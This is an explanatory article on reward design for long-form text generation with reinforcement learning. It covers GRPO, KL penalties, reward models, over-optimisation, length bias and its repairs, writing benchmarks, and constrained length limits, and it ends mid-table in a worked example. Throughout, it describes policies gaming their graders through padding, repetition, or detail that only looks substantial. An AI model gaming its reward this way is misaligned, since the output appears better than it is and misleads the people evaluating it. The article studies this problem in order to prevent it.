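# Reward design for long-form text generation with reinforcement learning: constraints, length and quality

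## How reinforcement learning trains a model to write long text

In reinforcement learning, a model, called the policy, makes many attempts at a task. A grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm then changes the policy so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The score is called the reward, and reward design means choosing how to score the attempts. The reward is obvious for games and arithmetic, but for a story, a legal draft or a market report it has to stand in for a reader's judgement. The policy may then learn to raise its reward through padding, repetition or stock phrases, which are easier than writing well. Designers therefore add constraints to the reward, such as a target length, a required format or a list of points that the text must cover.

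"Long-form" has no agreed minimum length, but papers on the subject mostly use it for texts of roughly 1,000 to over 10,000 words. *LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold for "ultra-long" at 2,000 words, and *ACE-RL* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains its models on 32,000 writing instructions with an average target of 2,269 words. Language models did not write at such lengths by default. *WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested sixteen models and found that most stopped at around 3,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and that the smaller models began to repeat themselves.

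The most likely reason these models wrote short texts is that their training examples were short. Developers had trained them by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict example answers word by word, and a model trained this way seldom writes anything longer than its longest examples. Texts of over 2,000 words make up about 0.1% of such data, according to a figure that *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data* (2024) takes from earlier work. Adding long examples helps up to a point. The models in *LongWriter* (2024) reached between 10,000 and 20,000 words but went no further, probably because fewer than a hundred of their examples ran to 20,000 words or more.

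More examples would presumably move the limit again, but in practice other language models write them, and Wu, Bai and colleagues object that imitation then caps quality at the level of those models. They add that the training objective rewards predicting the right next word and has no explicit term for the coherence of the whole text, so it doesn't directly penalize a contradiction between chapters two and nine. *LongWriter* provides some support for this. After a further round of training on preferences between whole texts, human annotators preferred the resulting model to the purely supervised one in 58% of cases.

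Reinforcement learning needs scores for the model's outputs but doesn't need example texts. In mathematics, a program can produce the score by comparing the model's final number with the correct one. This doesn't work for a report on flood defences, because there is no correct version to compare it with and two excellent reports might have almost no sentences in common.

### One training step

Most of the long-form recipes use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematics. Older methods train a second model, often as large as the policy, to estimate how good an average attempt would be. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that GRPO drops this second model and instead averages the scores of a group of attempts at the same prompt.

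Suppose the prompt asks for a 2,000-word report on flood defences. The policy writes several complete reports, known as rollouts. Four will do for an example, though Chen and colleagues draw 32. The grader gives each report a reward $r$, and the algorithm turns the rewards into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If the four rewards are 0.95, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.25, their mean is 0.60 and their standard deviation is 0.25, so the advantages are 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. The update makes the two reports with positive advantages more probable and the other two less probable, in proportion to the size of each advantage. A clipping rule keeps each update small. With the setting of 0.2 that Wu, Bai and colleagues use, there is no further incentive to raise the probability of a report with a positive advantage once it is 20% higher than under the policy that wrote the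 report. Training then moves on to the next batch of prompts.

Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, which matters more for long texts than for short ones. A report with one good section and one bad one receives a single score, so the update makes both sections more likely or both less likely. Training needs many rollouts to separate the effect of each part on the score.

The advantage also depends only on how a report's reward compares with the others in its group. The best of four bad reports still gets a positive advantage. Training makes a report with a reward of 0.65 more likely in the group above, but would make it less likely in a stronger group. When all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

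Dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of the gaps between rewards. Rewards of 0.635, 0.605, 0.595 and 0.565 give exactly the same advantages as before, although the reports' scores now differ by a tenth as much. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this as a trade-off. In tasks with correct answers, the prompts with little spread can be the hardest ones, where a rare success should produce a large update. The division seems harder to justify for essays, because a spread of a few hundredths may be only noise in the grader, and the formula still amplifies it.

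### The KL penalty, and recipes that leave it out

The standard GRPO objective also subtracts the term $\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \parallel \pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the copy. For each text the policy now writes, take the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the copy; the divergence is the average of these logarithms. It is zero when the two models are identical. At 10 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, the policy's texts are typically about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the copy, which over a text of 3,000 tokens is a very slight change per token. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes divergence. The penalty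 is meant to keep the policy's texts close to those the grader has seen, where its scores should be most reliable.

Both Wu, Bai and colleagues and Chen and colleagues remove this penalty, citing as precedent *DAPO* (2025), whose training objective has no KL term. *DAPO* checks each rollout for equivalence to a known answer, so a model that drifts from the original cannot easily fool the grader. This makes it a slightly awkward precedent for long-form text, where the grader doesn't guarantee that protection.

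### Where the score comes from

Without an answer key, designers get their scores from a reward model or from a verifier.

A reward model is a language model that has learned to predict which of two responses people prefer. Annotators read pairs of responses and pick the better one. Training then fits a scoring function $r(x,y)$, for prompt $x$ and response $y$, to a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

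$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two reports have equal scores, the formula predicts that readers will split evenly between them. If one report leads by one point, it predicts that about 73% will prefer that report, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero. This doesn't affect GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean anyway. A more serious drawback is that a single number has to represent everything readers care about. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes this as lossy compression, in which the score preserves features that are easy to learn and regularly accompanied approval,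 such as an authoritative tone or tidy formatting, better than subtler virtues. Length is another such feature.

A verifier has a narrower task, which is to judge whether a response meets one stated criterion, such as "does the report estimate the cost of each option?" The verifier of Chen and colleagues gives 1 for a criterion fully met, 0.5 for one partly met and 0 otherwise, and the reward is the mean over all criteria. The list of criteria for a prompt is called a rubric or a checklist. This method needs no preference data, and it shows a designer which criteria a text missed. But the word "verifier" makes the judgment sound more reliable than it is, because in mathematics and programming it usually means a program that runs a test. In long-form writing it means another language model giving an opinion, with whatever blind spots that model has.

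### Three meanings of "constraint"

The literature uses "constraint" for three different arrangements, and a limit of 1,000 words can illustrate each of them.

A length limit may be one of the requirements that a verifier checks. If the rubric has five criteria of equal weight and one of them is "at most 1,000 words", a text over the limit loses a fifth of its marks. If each criterion is marked pass or fail, a text of 1,050 words loses as much for its length as one of 5,000.

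A constraint may take the form of a penalty, a term that the designer subtracts from the reward. For example, the designer might subtract 0.1 for every hundred words beyond a length limit. The policy will keep exceeding the limit if doing so raises its quality score by more than the penalty. The KL term is a penalty of this type, weighted by $\beta$.

Or it may be a hard limit in the sense of constrained optimisation: find the policy with the highest quality among those whose texts average no more than 1,000 words. No amount of quality buys an exception. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat drift in this way, with $\hat r$ as the learned score and $K$ as the budget:

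$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[\hat r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_0)\big] \le K$$

A length limit applies to the average over prompts, so individual texts can still exceed it. With a fixed length penalty, the designer has to train the model to find out how long its texts will be. Setting a limit instead lets the designer choose the maximum average length in advance, but how much the limit reduces quality only becomes clear after training.

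### Over-optimisation

All these scores are proxies for quality, and training maximises the proxies instead of quality itself. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises the proxy in ways its designers did not intend. Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. The general idea, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurement of over-optimisation for language models.

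Tracking a decline in real quality throughout training would take a great many human judgments, so researchers at OpenAI used a model in place of people. They chose a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard and defined its scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers used most of those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then trained policies against the proxies with reinforcement learning. The policies never received the gold score, but the researchers could check it at every stage.

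The gold score rose at first and later declined. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, this curve fitted the reinforcement-learning runs:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

(This $\beta$ is a fitted constant, unrelated to the drift penalty above.) The gold score peaks where its slope is zero, at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and its value there is $\beta d^*$. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the peak is at $d \approx 2.7$, or a divergence of about 7.4 nats, with a gold score of 1.36. The gold score returns to its starting level when $d$ reaches $e$ times the peak distance, here $d \approx 7.4$, so all the apparent progress since the start of training is then an artefact of the proxy.

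Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and roughly the same $\alpha$, which makes the peak higher and moves it to a greater divergence. More preference data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The policy with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise sooner than the one with 1.2 billion, and both peaked at nearly the same divergence. Gao and colleagues use length as an example to explain the fall after the peak. If longer answers were always better in the data, the proxy learns to score them higher, and continues to do so at lengths where longer is no longer better. They had seen policies write very long answers where short ones would have been enough.

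Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty did not improve the gold score that a policy reached at a given divergence. It only made training settle earlier, much like stopping the run early. This suggests that omitting the penalty, as some recipes do, is less risky than it sounds if the run is short. The long-form runs are short, with 150 steps for Wu, Bai and colleagues and 200 for Chen and colleagues. However, the number of steps is a poor measure of how far a policy has moved from its starting point, and Gao and colleagues warn that their finding may depend on their particular settings.

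The experiment used GPT-3 models and general instructions rather than long writing. Its gold standard was itself a reward model, so it could not measure any gap between that model and what people actually want. The shape of the curve has still held up fairly well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. It also tested a correction for length, which changed the balance between drift and win rate but did not relieve the over-optimisation and may have worsened it. This was an early hint that blocking one known exploit does not necessarily remove the optimisation pressure that produced it.

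Aouad and colleagues have since studied how far a policy can safely drift for a given amount of preference data. In their model, the gain in true quality grows no faster than $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the drift budget. Experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons closely matched this result. Because of the logarithm, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats of drift. Ordinary training has no gold model, so the designer sees only the proxy reward, which keeps rising both before and after true quality peaks.

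### WritingBench and Arena-Write

Researchers use outside benchmarks to test whether a trained policy writes better or only scores higher on the reward it was trained on. Two of these benchmarks recur in this field.

WritingBench was first released in March 2025 with 1,239 prompts in six domains, from academic and legal writing to literature and advertising. Many prompts include source material, and the average prompt is about 1,500 tokens long. Only 214 specify a length. A language model wrote five criteria for each prompt. A judge scores a response from 1 to 10 on each criterion and averages the scores. Wu, Mei and colleagues trained a critic model with 7 billion parameters to do this scoring, using 50,000 examples gathered with the help of language models. Wu, Bai and colleagues describe those examples as human-annotated, which seems to be a mistake.

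To check the critic, five annotators compared pairs of responses to 300 prompts. The critic agreed with them 83% of the time, compared with 87% for Claude-3.5-Sonnet as judge and 79% for ChatGPT-4o. Claude's agreement dropped to 65% with one fixed set of criteria for all prompts, which is decent evidence for writing separate criteria for each prompt. Agreement of 83% is reasonable for ranking different models, but the critic still disagreed with the annotators on about one pair in six. The check also used ordinary responses, so it didn't test the critic on texts from a policy that had trained hard against a similar grader.

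Arena-Write, assembled by Wu, Bai and colleagues, is a smaller benchmark of 100 real user requests, 40% of which call for more than 2,000 words. Qwen2.5-72B judges each response against those of six fixed rival models, and the 600 comparisons produce an Elo rating, as used in chess. The benchmark's description gives no rate of agreement between this judge and human readers. Qwen2.5-72B is also one of the six rivals and the starting point for the reward model used to train LongWriter-Zero. Any preferences that the judge and the reward model share would favour LongWriter-Zero. In a separate comparison, human annotators also favoured LongWriter-Zero but gave more ties.

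Scores on these benchmarks cannot be compared directly across papers. According to X-PLUG's repository, *WritingBench* (2025), the maintainers cut the benchmark to 1,000 prompts on 29 April 2025, revised the criteria and scoring instructions, and switched to Claude-3.7-Sonnet as judge. For the conference version, Wu, Mei and colleagues also retrained the critic on 155,000 examples scored by Claude-3.7. Its agreement with annotators barely changed, at 84%, but it gave much lower scores. DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 8.55 to 7.70, and the original LongWriter's fell from 7.91 to 6.27. The table compares scores from both versions with those in ACE-RL, which are divided by ten here.

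| Model | First version, March 2025 | Conference version | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-Preview | 8.15 | 6.89 | 6.86 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct | 7.90 | 6.40 | 6.53 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7.01 | 5.05 | 5.04 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 8.69 (its authors' own figure) | not listed | 8.03 |

Scores can only be usefully compared within a single paper's table, under a single judge. LongWriter-Zero scores 8.69 on this scale in its own paper but 8.03 in ACE-RL's table. The best small model in ACE-RL scores 8.26, so it looks worse than LongWriter-Zero across the two papers but is ahead when one judge scores both. Arena-Write has the same problem, since Chen and colleagues replaced its judge with the larger Qwen3-235B and report win rates instead of Elo ratings.

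## Length bias: how early preference rewards paid for longer answers

When developers began training chat models on human preferences, the models' answers grew longer. Several teams noticed this and mostly dismissed it as a side effect of the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that extra length accounted for most of the apparent improvement on two of their three datasets.

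### Splitting the gain

They used models with 7 billion parameters and three sets of preference data. WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons between answers to open questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical forum Stack Exchange, and the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of conversational replies that a language model wrote, with a prompt designed to make one reply in each pair worse. For each dataset, they fitted a reward model and trained a policy against it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that GRPO simplifies.

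They then grouped the answers from before and after training by length, in buckets 20 tokens wide, and compared the average reward within each bucket. A rise within a bucket has little to do with length. The rest of the gain comes from answers getting longer, since longer answers already earned higher rewards before training. On WebGPT the reward rose by 0.82 in total, but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length.

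The 2% figure is shaky because the old and new WebGPT answers hardly overlapped in length, which left few buckets to compare. In a run with a KL penalty three times as strong, the answers stayed closer to their original length, and the share was 15%. On Stack it was 53%, probably in part because the answers were already near the maximum length.

In one sample answer, the WebGPT model before training explained why adults don't roll out of bed in a single sentence about muscle memory. After training, it also covered discomfort, the risk of injury, medical conditions and medication, and concluded that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort. The longer answers were not always worse. When asked which mixture a magnet can separate, the model chose paper and plastic cups before training, but afterwards it correctly chose iron and aluminium nails and explained this at length.

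### A reward that only counts tokens

Singhal and colleagues next replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content, where $T$ is a target length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{T} - 1\right|$$

A text of the target length scores 1, and a text half as long scores 0.5. OpenAI models, simulating human annotators, compared the policies trained on this score with the starting model.

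| Dataset | Tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain at equal length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A reward formula that ignores content did about as well as a reward model trained on tens of thousands of preferences. A win rate near 60% is therefore weak evidence that a policy has learned anything about content from a learned reward.

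Any bias towards long answers in the simulated annotators doesn't seem to explain the whole result. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the original WebGPT model and kept the longest, these averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons. The policy rewarded for length won 56% with shorter answers, averaging 118 tokens. They suspect that the KL penalty explains the difference. Repetition is an easy way to lengthen a text, but repetitive text is improbable under the original model, so the penalty discourages it and favours added detail. Without the penalty, the win rate on RLCD fell from 64% to 51%, although on Stack it fell by only one point. If they are right, long-form training without a KL penalty needs another way to discourage repetition.

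### Seven attempted repairs

Four of the fixes changed the reinforcement learning: a stronger KL penalty, a length penalty, rescaled rewards, and the removal of long outputs from training. In every successful run, answers were still longer than the starting model's, and the reward was lower than with standard training. The length penalty worked only on RLCD, and removing long outputs worked only on WebGPT. In the other runs, the reward did not rise.

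The main source of the bias was the reward model. The longer answer was preferred in 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs, yet the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same question was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. Tracking individual pairs during training suggested that this fairly mild preference for longer answers grew because length was easy to learn and the reward models learned little else. They remained unsure about most pairs. The pairs they learned with confidence were mostly those with a longer preferred answer, and their confident mistakes were mostly on pairs with a shorter preferred answer.

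Three other attempts to reduce length bias changed the preference data or how the reward model learned from it. One removed preference pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT this eliminated the correlation between length and reward, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On RLCD the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing. The method worked well only on Stack, where the new policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before training, and beat the standard policy's answers 57% of the time. This was presumably because the Stack data had other features that were easy to learn.

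By contrast, PPO training against a reward model for harmlessness did not lengthen the answers. The model's scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, since refusals are short and usually harmless. Whether PPO lengthens text therefore depends on the reward.

### A worked model of overshoot

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and it assumes that the policy changes nothing but length. Suppose that quality $Q$ peaks at a length $L^*$ and falls with the square of the distance from it, and that the grader adds a bonus of $b$ per unit of length:

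$$Q(L) = Q^* - a(L - L^*)^2, \qquad r(L) = Q(L) + bL$$

The reward is highest where its slope, $-2a(L - L^*) + b$, is zero. This gives the length at which the policy settles and the quality that it loses:

$$L = L^* + \frac{b}{2a}, \qquad Q^* - Q(L) = a\left(\frac{b}{2a}\right)^2 = \frac{b^2}{4a}$$

If quality is measured on a ten-point scale and length in hundreds of words, with a best length of 2,000 words, $a = 0.02$ and $b = 0.2$, the policy writes 2,500 words. Its quality is half a point lower than at 2,000 words, but its reward is half a point higher. Below 2,000 words, quality and reward rise together, so the bias does no harm to a policy that writes too little. Past 2,000 words, quality falls, but reward keeps rising until 2,500. Doubling the bias doubles the overshoot and quadruples the loss of quality.

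A penalty of exactly $b$ per unit of length cancels the bias even if the best length varies by prompt, but not if the bias itself varies. Suppose $b$ is 0 for half the prompts and 0.4 for the rest. With no penalty, texts for the first half are the right length, while texts for the rest run 1,000 words over and lose two points each. With a uniform penalty of 0.2, texts for the first half are 500 words too short and the others 500 words too long, so each loses half a point. The average loss falls from 1 point to 0.5, but texts for the first half are worse than with no penalty.

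In mathematics, *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trained policies with a reward whose raw scores fell as responses grew longer. Responses became 35% shorter with no correction for length, and 34% longer with the full correction, reaching the maximum length allowed in training. In both cases, response length changed in the direction the reward still favored.

### ODIN: two heads, one discarded

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, tried to separate length from quality inside the reward model. Their model has two output layers, or heads, on top of the same language model. One produces a quality score $r^Q$ and the other a length score $r^L$. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

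$$-\log \sigma\big(\Delta r^Q + \Delta r^L\big) \;+\; \lambda_L\big(|\rho(r^Q, L)| - \rho(r^L, L)\big) \;+\; \lambda_O\,|W_Q W_L^\top|$$

$\Delta$ is the score of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, so the first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss applied to the two heads together. The middle term uses $\rho$, the correlation with length across a training batch, and applies to both responses in a pair. It is lowest when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. The last term is zero when the heads' weight vectors, $W_Q$ and $W_L$, are at right angles, which encourages the heads to use different features. A quality head with zero weights would also satisfy the last two terms, so the method normalises the weights to prevent this. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality head.

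On a test set of human preferences, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.45 to −0.03, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. To judge the policies fairly, *ODIN* compares them at equal average length. Policies trained on the quality head scored higher than those trained on an ordinary reward model, with or without a length penalty, at all lengths of 210 tokens or more. Eight student raters also preferred them, most clearly at 260 tokens, the longest length tested but still far shorter than long-form writing.

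The reward model's accuracy is less encouraging when broken down by response length. Annotators preferred the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. ODIN agreed with them on 82% of those pairs, compared with 87% for the ordinary reward model. On pairs where they preferred the shorter response, ODIN's accuracy was 45%, higher than the ordinary model's 39% but still below chance. These figures imply that ODIN chose the longer response in about 73% of all pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model.

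This can happen even with an overall correlation near zero, probably because the loss measures correlation across a batch of different prompts. Scores can be unrelated to length across prompts and still favour the longer of two responses to the same prompt. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so this remaining bias would affect training.

### The same repair in evaluation

AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, uses a GPT-4 model to compare each response with one from a baseline model. Models could easily raise their scores by giving longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked the baseline model for concise or detailed answers and compared them with its ordinary answers. The win rate was 22.9% for the concise answers and 64.3% for the detailed ones.

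Their correction is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choices from three terms:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\Big(\text{model} + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta L}{\text{std}(\Delta L)} + \text{instruction}\Big)$$

$\Delta L$ is the difference in length, and the tanh function limits the effect of very large differences. The instruction term accounts for the difficulty of each prompt. Setting the length term to zero estimates how often the model would have won with answers as long as the baseline's, much as discarding the length head removes the length component from the reward during training. This adjustment narrowed the range of win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the correlation between the benchmark's rankings and those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

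The coefficient $\phi$ is the same for every instruction, so the method has the same weakness as a uniform penalty. It also treats length as irrelevant to quality, which is reasonable for short chat answers but not when a user has asked for 3,000 words and received 900.

### Overcorrection in newer graders

Developers of reward models have since worked to remove length bias, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. The models chose between a wrong answer and a correct one, which was either concise (about 170 words) or padded (about 480). An older model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, trained on data selected to remove that preference, penalised padding enough that they preferred some wrong answers to correct but wordy ones, which corresponds to a negative $b$ in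 the worked model.

Repairs to finished reward models can have a similar effect. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) estimates how a model's scores change with length and subtracts the trend, without retraining. This improved 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points on a standard benchmark. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) re-tested the method on five reward models. Across prompts, the average size of the correlation with length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, all four state-of-the-art models now favoured shorter responses, and three depended on length more strongly than before the repair. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting the correction to each prompt instead, and reports less verbosity and better responses overall.

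A repair for length bias can shorten responses but introduce other problems. In one GRPO experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, a length penalty cut responses from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on factual questions fell from 56% to 41% and the policy expressed more confidence in its answers. Their explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models already give hedged answers lower scores. They surveyed 30 published repairs, and none had enough reported evidence to rule out this kind of side effect.

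The evidence on whether language models used as judges favour longer text is mixed. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, found that four judges chose the longer of two summaries in 74% of decided cases, and in 57% when the summaries were nearly equal in length. They had no human ratings, so some of the longer summaries may have been better. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) detected a bias toward verbose answers in all five of the 2026 judges it tested. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured almost no such bias in 21 judges, but warns against generalising from its single test.

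Some of this disagreement may come from differences in the kind of extra text. The judges in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) penalised obvious filler, but several rewarded elaboration that added no quality, while the frontier models were close to neutral. This suggests that in long-form training, plain padding is no longer a promising way to exploit the reward, but unnecessary detail that looks substantial may still be.

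### Long-form RewardBench

Most of this evidence comes from answers of a few hundred tokens. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on longer text. It covers question answering, writing from retrieved documents, chat, creative and report writing, and mathematical reasoning, with 227 to 458 prompts in each category. More than 15 language models wrote the responses. Outside mathematics, GPT-4o wrote weighted criteria for each prompt and scored the responses against them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then confirmed that one response was clearly better than three others. A reward model gets credit only if it ranks that response above all three, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. In mathematics, it chooses between one correct and one incorrect solution.

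The better responses average 3,208 tokens and the worse ones 2,741. Huang and colleagues argue that this difference need not reflect a bias, because detail is often useful in long answers. That is plausible, but language models made the judgments, and a grader that simply favours length would score some points. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with those judges on long text and cannot isolate length bias.

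A reward model with only 3 billion parameters had the highest score, 74.9%. The table compares some of these scores with scores on two general benchmarks that use shorter responses. A classifier outputs a number, while a generative model writes its judgment as text.

| Grader | Type | Long-form RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | classifier | 74.9 | 74.9 | not listed |
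| GPT-4.1 | generative | 74.6 | 72.3 | not listed |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | classifier | 74.4 | 76.1 | 90.2 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | classifier | 72.7 | 76.5 | 95.1 |
| GPT-4o | generative | 60.9 | 64.9 | 86.7 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that reward models perform much worse on long text than on general text, but the gap nearly disappears when the comparison is with RewardBench 2. The 22 graders listed average about 70% on long text and 72% on RewardBench 2. Scores on RewardBench 1 are much higher, but that benchmark uses pairs, where guessing succeeds half the time. RewardBench 2 is a fairer comparison because it mostly asks for the best of four responses. Picking the best of several responses seems to be hard at any length.

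Generative graders did much worse when they scored responses one at a time, as a verifier does in reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1 fell from 74.6% to 53.1% and GPT-4o from 60.9% to 41.1%, largely because they often gave different responses the same score, which the benchmark counts as an error. In GRPO, tied scores would not push the policy toward the better text.

A further test measured how well graders detect a single flaw in a long text. Gemini 2.5 answered 100 prompts with responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and the researchers inserted a false or harmful statement into one copy of each response and a harmless counterpart at the same place in another. GPT-4o became less accurate as the texts grew longer, and it missed errors in the middle more often than those near the beginning or end. A Skywork classifier with 8 billion parameters lost less accuracy as length increased, but it was most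 accurate when the error came near the end. A policy trained with such a classifier as its reward would be penalized less for a false claim early in a report than for the same claim in the conclusion.

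## Constrained optimisation: limits whose weight is learned during training

A length penalty works best when its weight matches the grader's bias towards length, but designers rarely know how large that bias is. In constrained optimisation, the designer sets a limit instead, and training adjusts the weight until the policy stays within it. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to counter over-optimisation in a policy trained on several rewards.

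### Where each reward stops helping

The policy was GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, trained to write the next turn in an everyday conversation. Two rewards compared each reply with the one in the original transcript. METEOR, a metric from machine translation, measures overlap in words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent reward is 1 if a classifier labels the reply as doing the same thing as the original, such as asking a question or giving information, and 0 otherwise.

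The researchers first trained policies on one reward at a time, either METEOR or intent, without a KL penalty, and tracked a separate evaluation score. Under either reward, the evaluation score rose and then fell, as the gold score did for Gao and colleagues. The researchers use "proxy point" for the reward value at which the evaluation score peaks. Stopping early doesn't solve the problem for a policy trained on both rewards, because it is unlikely to reach both proxy points at the same time, and a stopping time that suits METEOR may be too early or too late for intent.

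The proxy points also shift when a policy pursues both rewards, because the two scores are correlated. To find the best combination, Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface that predicts the evaluation score from METEOR and intent together. Its highest point differed from the two separate peaks. None of the runs had reached that point, so it was a prediction, but thresholds based on it worked better than those based on the separate peaks. The main experiments used thresholds of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, which means that 48% of replies should match the original's intent.

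### From a limit to a price

Let $v_i(\pi)$ be the average value of reward $i$ under the policy $\pi$, let $\theta_i$ be its threshold, and let $v_0$ be the main objective. The constrained problem is:

$$\max_{\pi}\ v_0(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v_i(\pi) \ge \theta_i, \quad i = 1, \dots, N$$

Reinforcement learning needs a single score to maximise. The standard solution is the Lagrangian, which gives each limit a weight $\mu_i$, called a Lagrange multiplier:

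$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\mu \ge 0}\ \ v_0(\pi) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mu_i \big(v_i(\pi) - \theta_i\big)$$

If the policy violates limit $i$, the bracket is negative, and a larger $\mu_i$ can make the total arbitrarily low, so the best policy must satisfy the limit. If the policy satisfies the limit with room to spare, the minimum is at $\mu_i = 0$ and the limit has no effect. If the policy meets the limit exactly, $\mu_i$ measures how much of the main objective one more unit of reward $i$ is worth.

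Training alternates between two steps. The first holds the multipliers fixed and updates the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of rewards. The second updates each multiplier, with a step size $\eta$:

$$\mu_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \mu_i + \eta\,(\theta_i - v_i)\big)$$

The multiplier increases while the policy falls short of the threshold and decreases once the policy exceeds it. For an upper limit, such as a maximum length, the bracket has the opposite sign. For an exact target, the multiplier can also become negative, which turns the reward into a penalty whenever the policy overshoots. Many PPO implementations adjust the KL coefficient similarly, raising it when the policy drifts further than a set amount.

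The most successful version in the dialogue experiment minimised drift from the original model while requiring both rewards to hit their thresholds exactly. Aouad and colleagues' formula instead maximises reward subject to a limit on drift.

### Three updates for a word limit

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, apply the method to length. Their rule compares a batch's average length $\bar L$ with a budget $B$:

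$$\lambda \leftarrow \text{clip}\Big(\lambda + \eta\Big(\frac{\bar L}{B} - 1\Big),\ 0,\ \Lambda\Big)$$

Clipping keeps the multiplier $\lambda$ between zero and a ceiling $\Lambda$. A response of length $L$ and quality $r$ scores $r - \lambda \max\{(L - B)/B,\ 0\}$, so the penalty applies only to length above the budget $B$.

Suppose the budget is 2,000 words, the step size is 0.2 and the multiplier starts at zero. One report on flood defences has 2,000 words and a quality of 0.60. Another has 3,000 words and a quality of 0.65. The shorter report always scores 0.600, while the score of the longer one depends on the multiplier:

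| Update | Average length of batch | Change in $\lambda$ | New $\lambda$ | Score of 3,000-word report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0 | 0.650 |
| 1 | 3,000 words | +0.10 | 0.10 | 0.600 |
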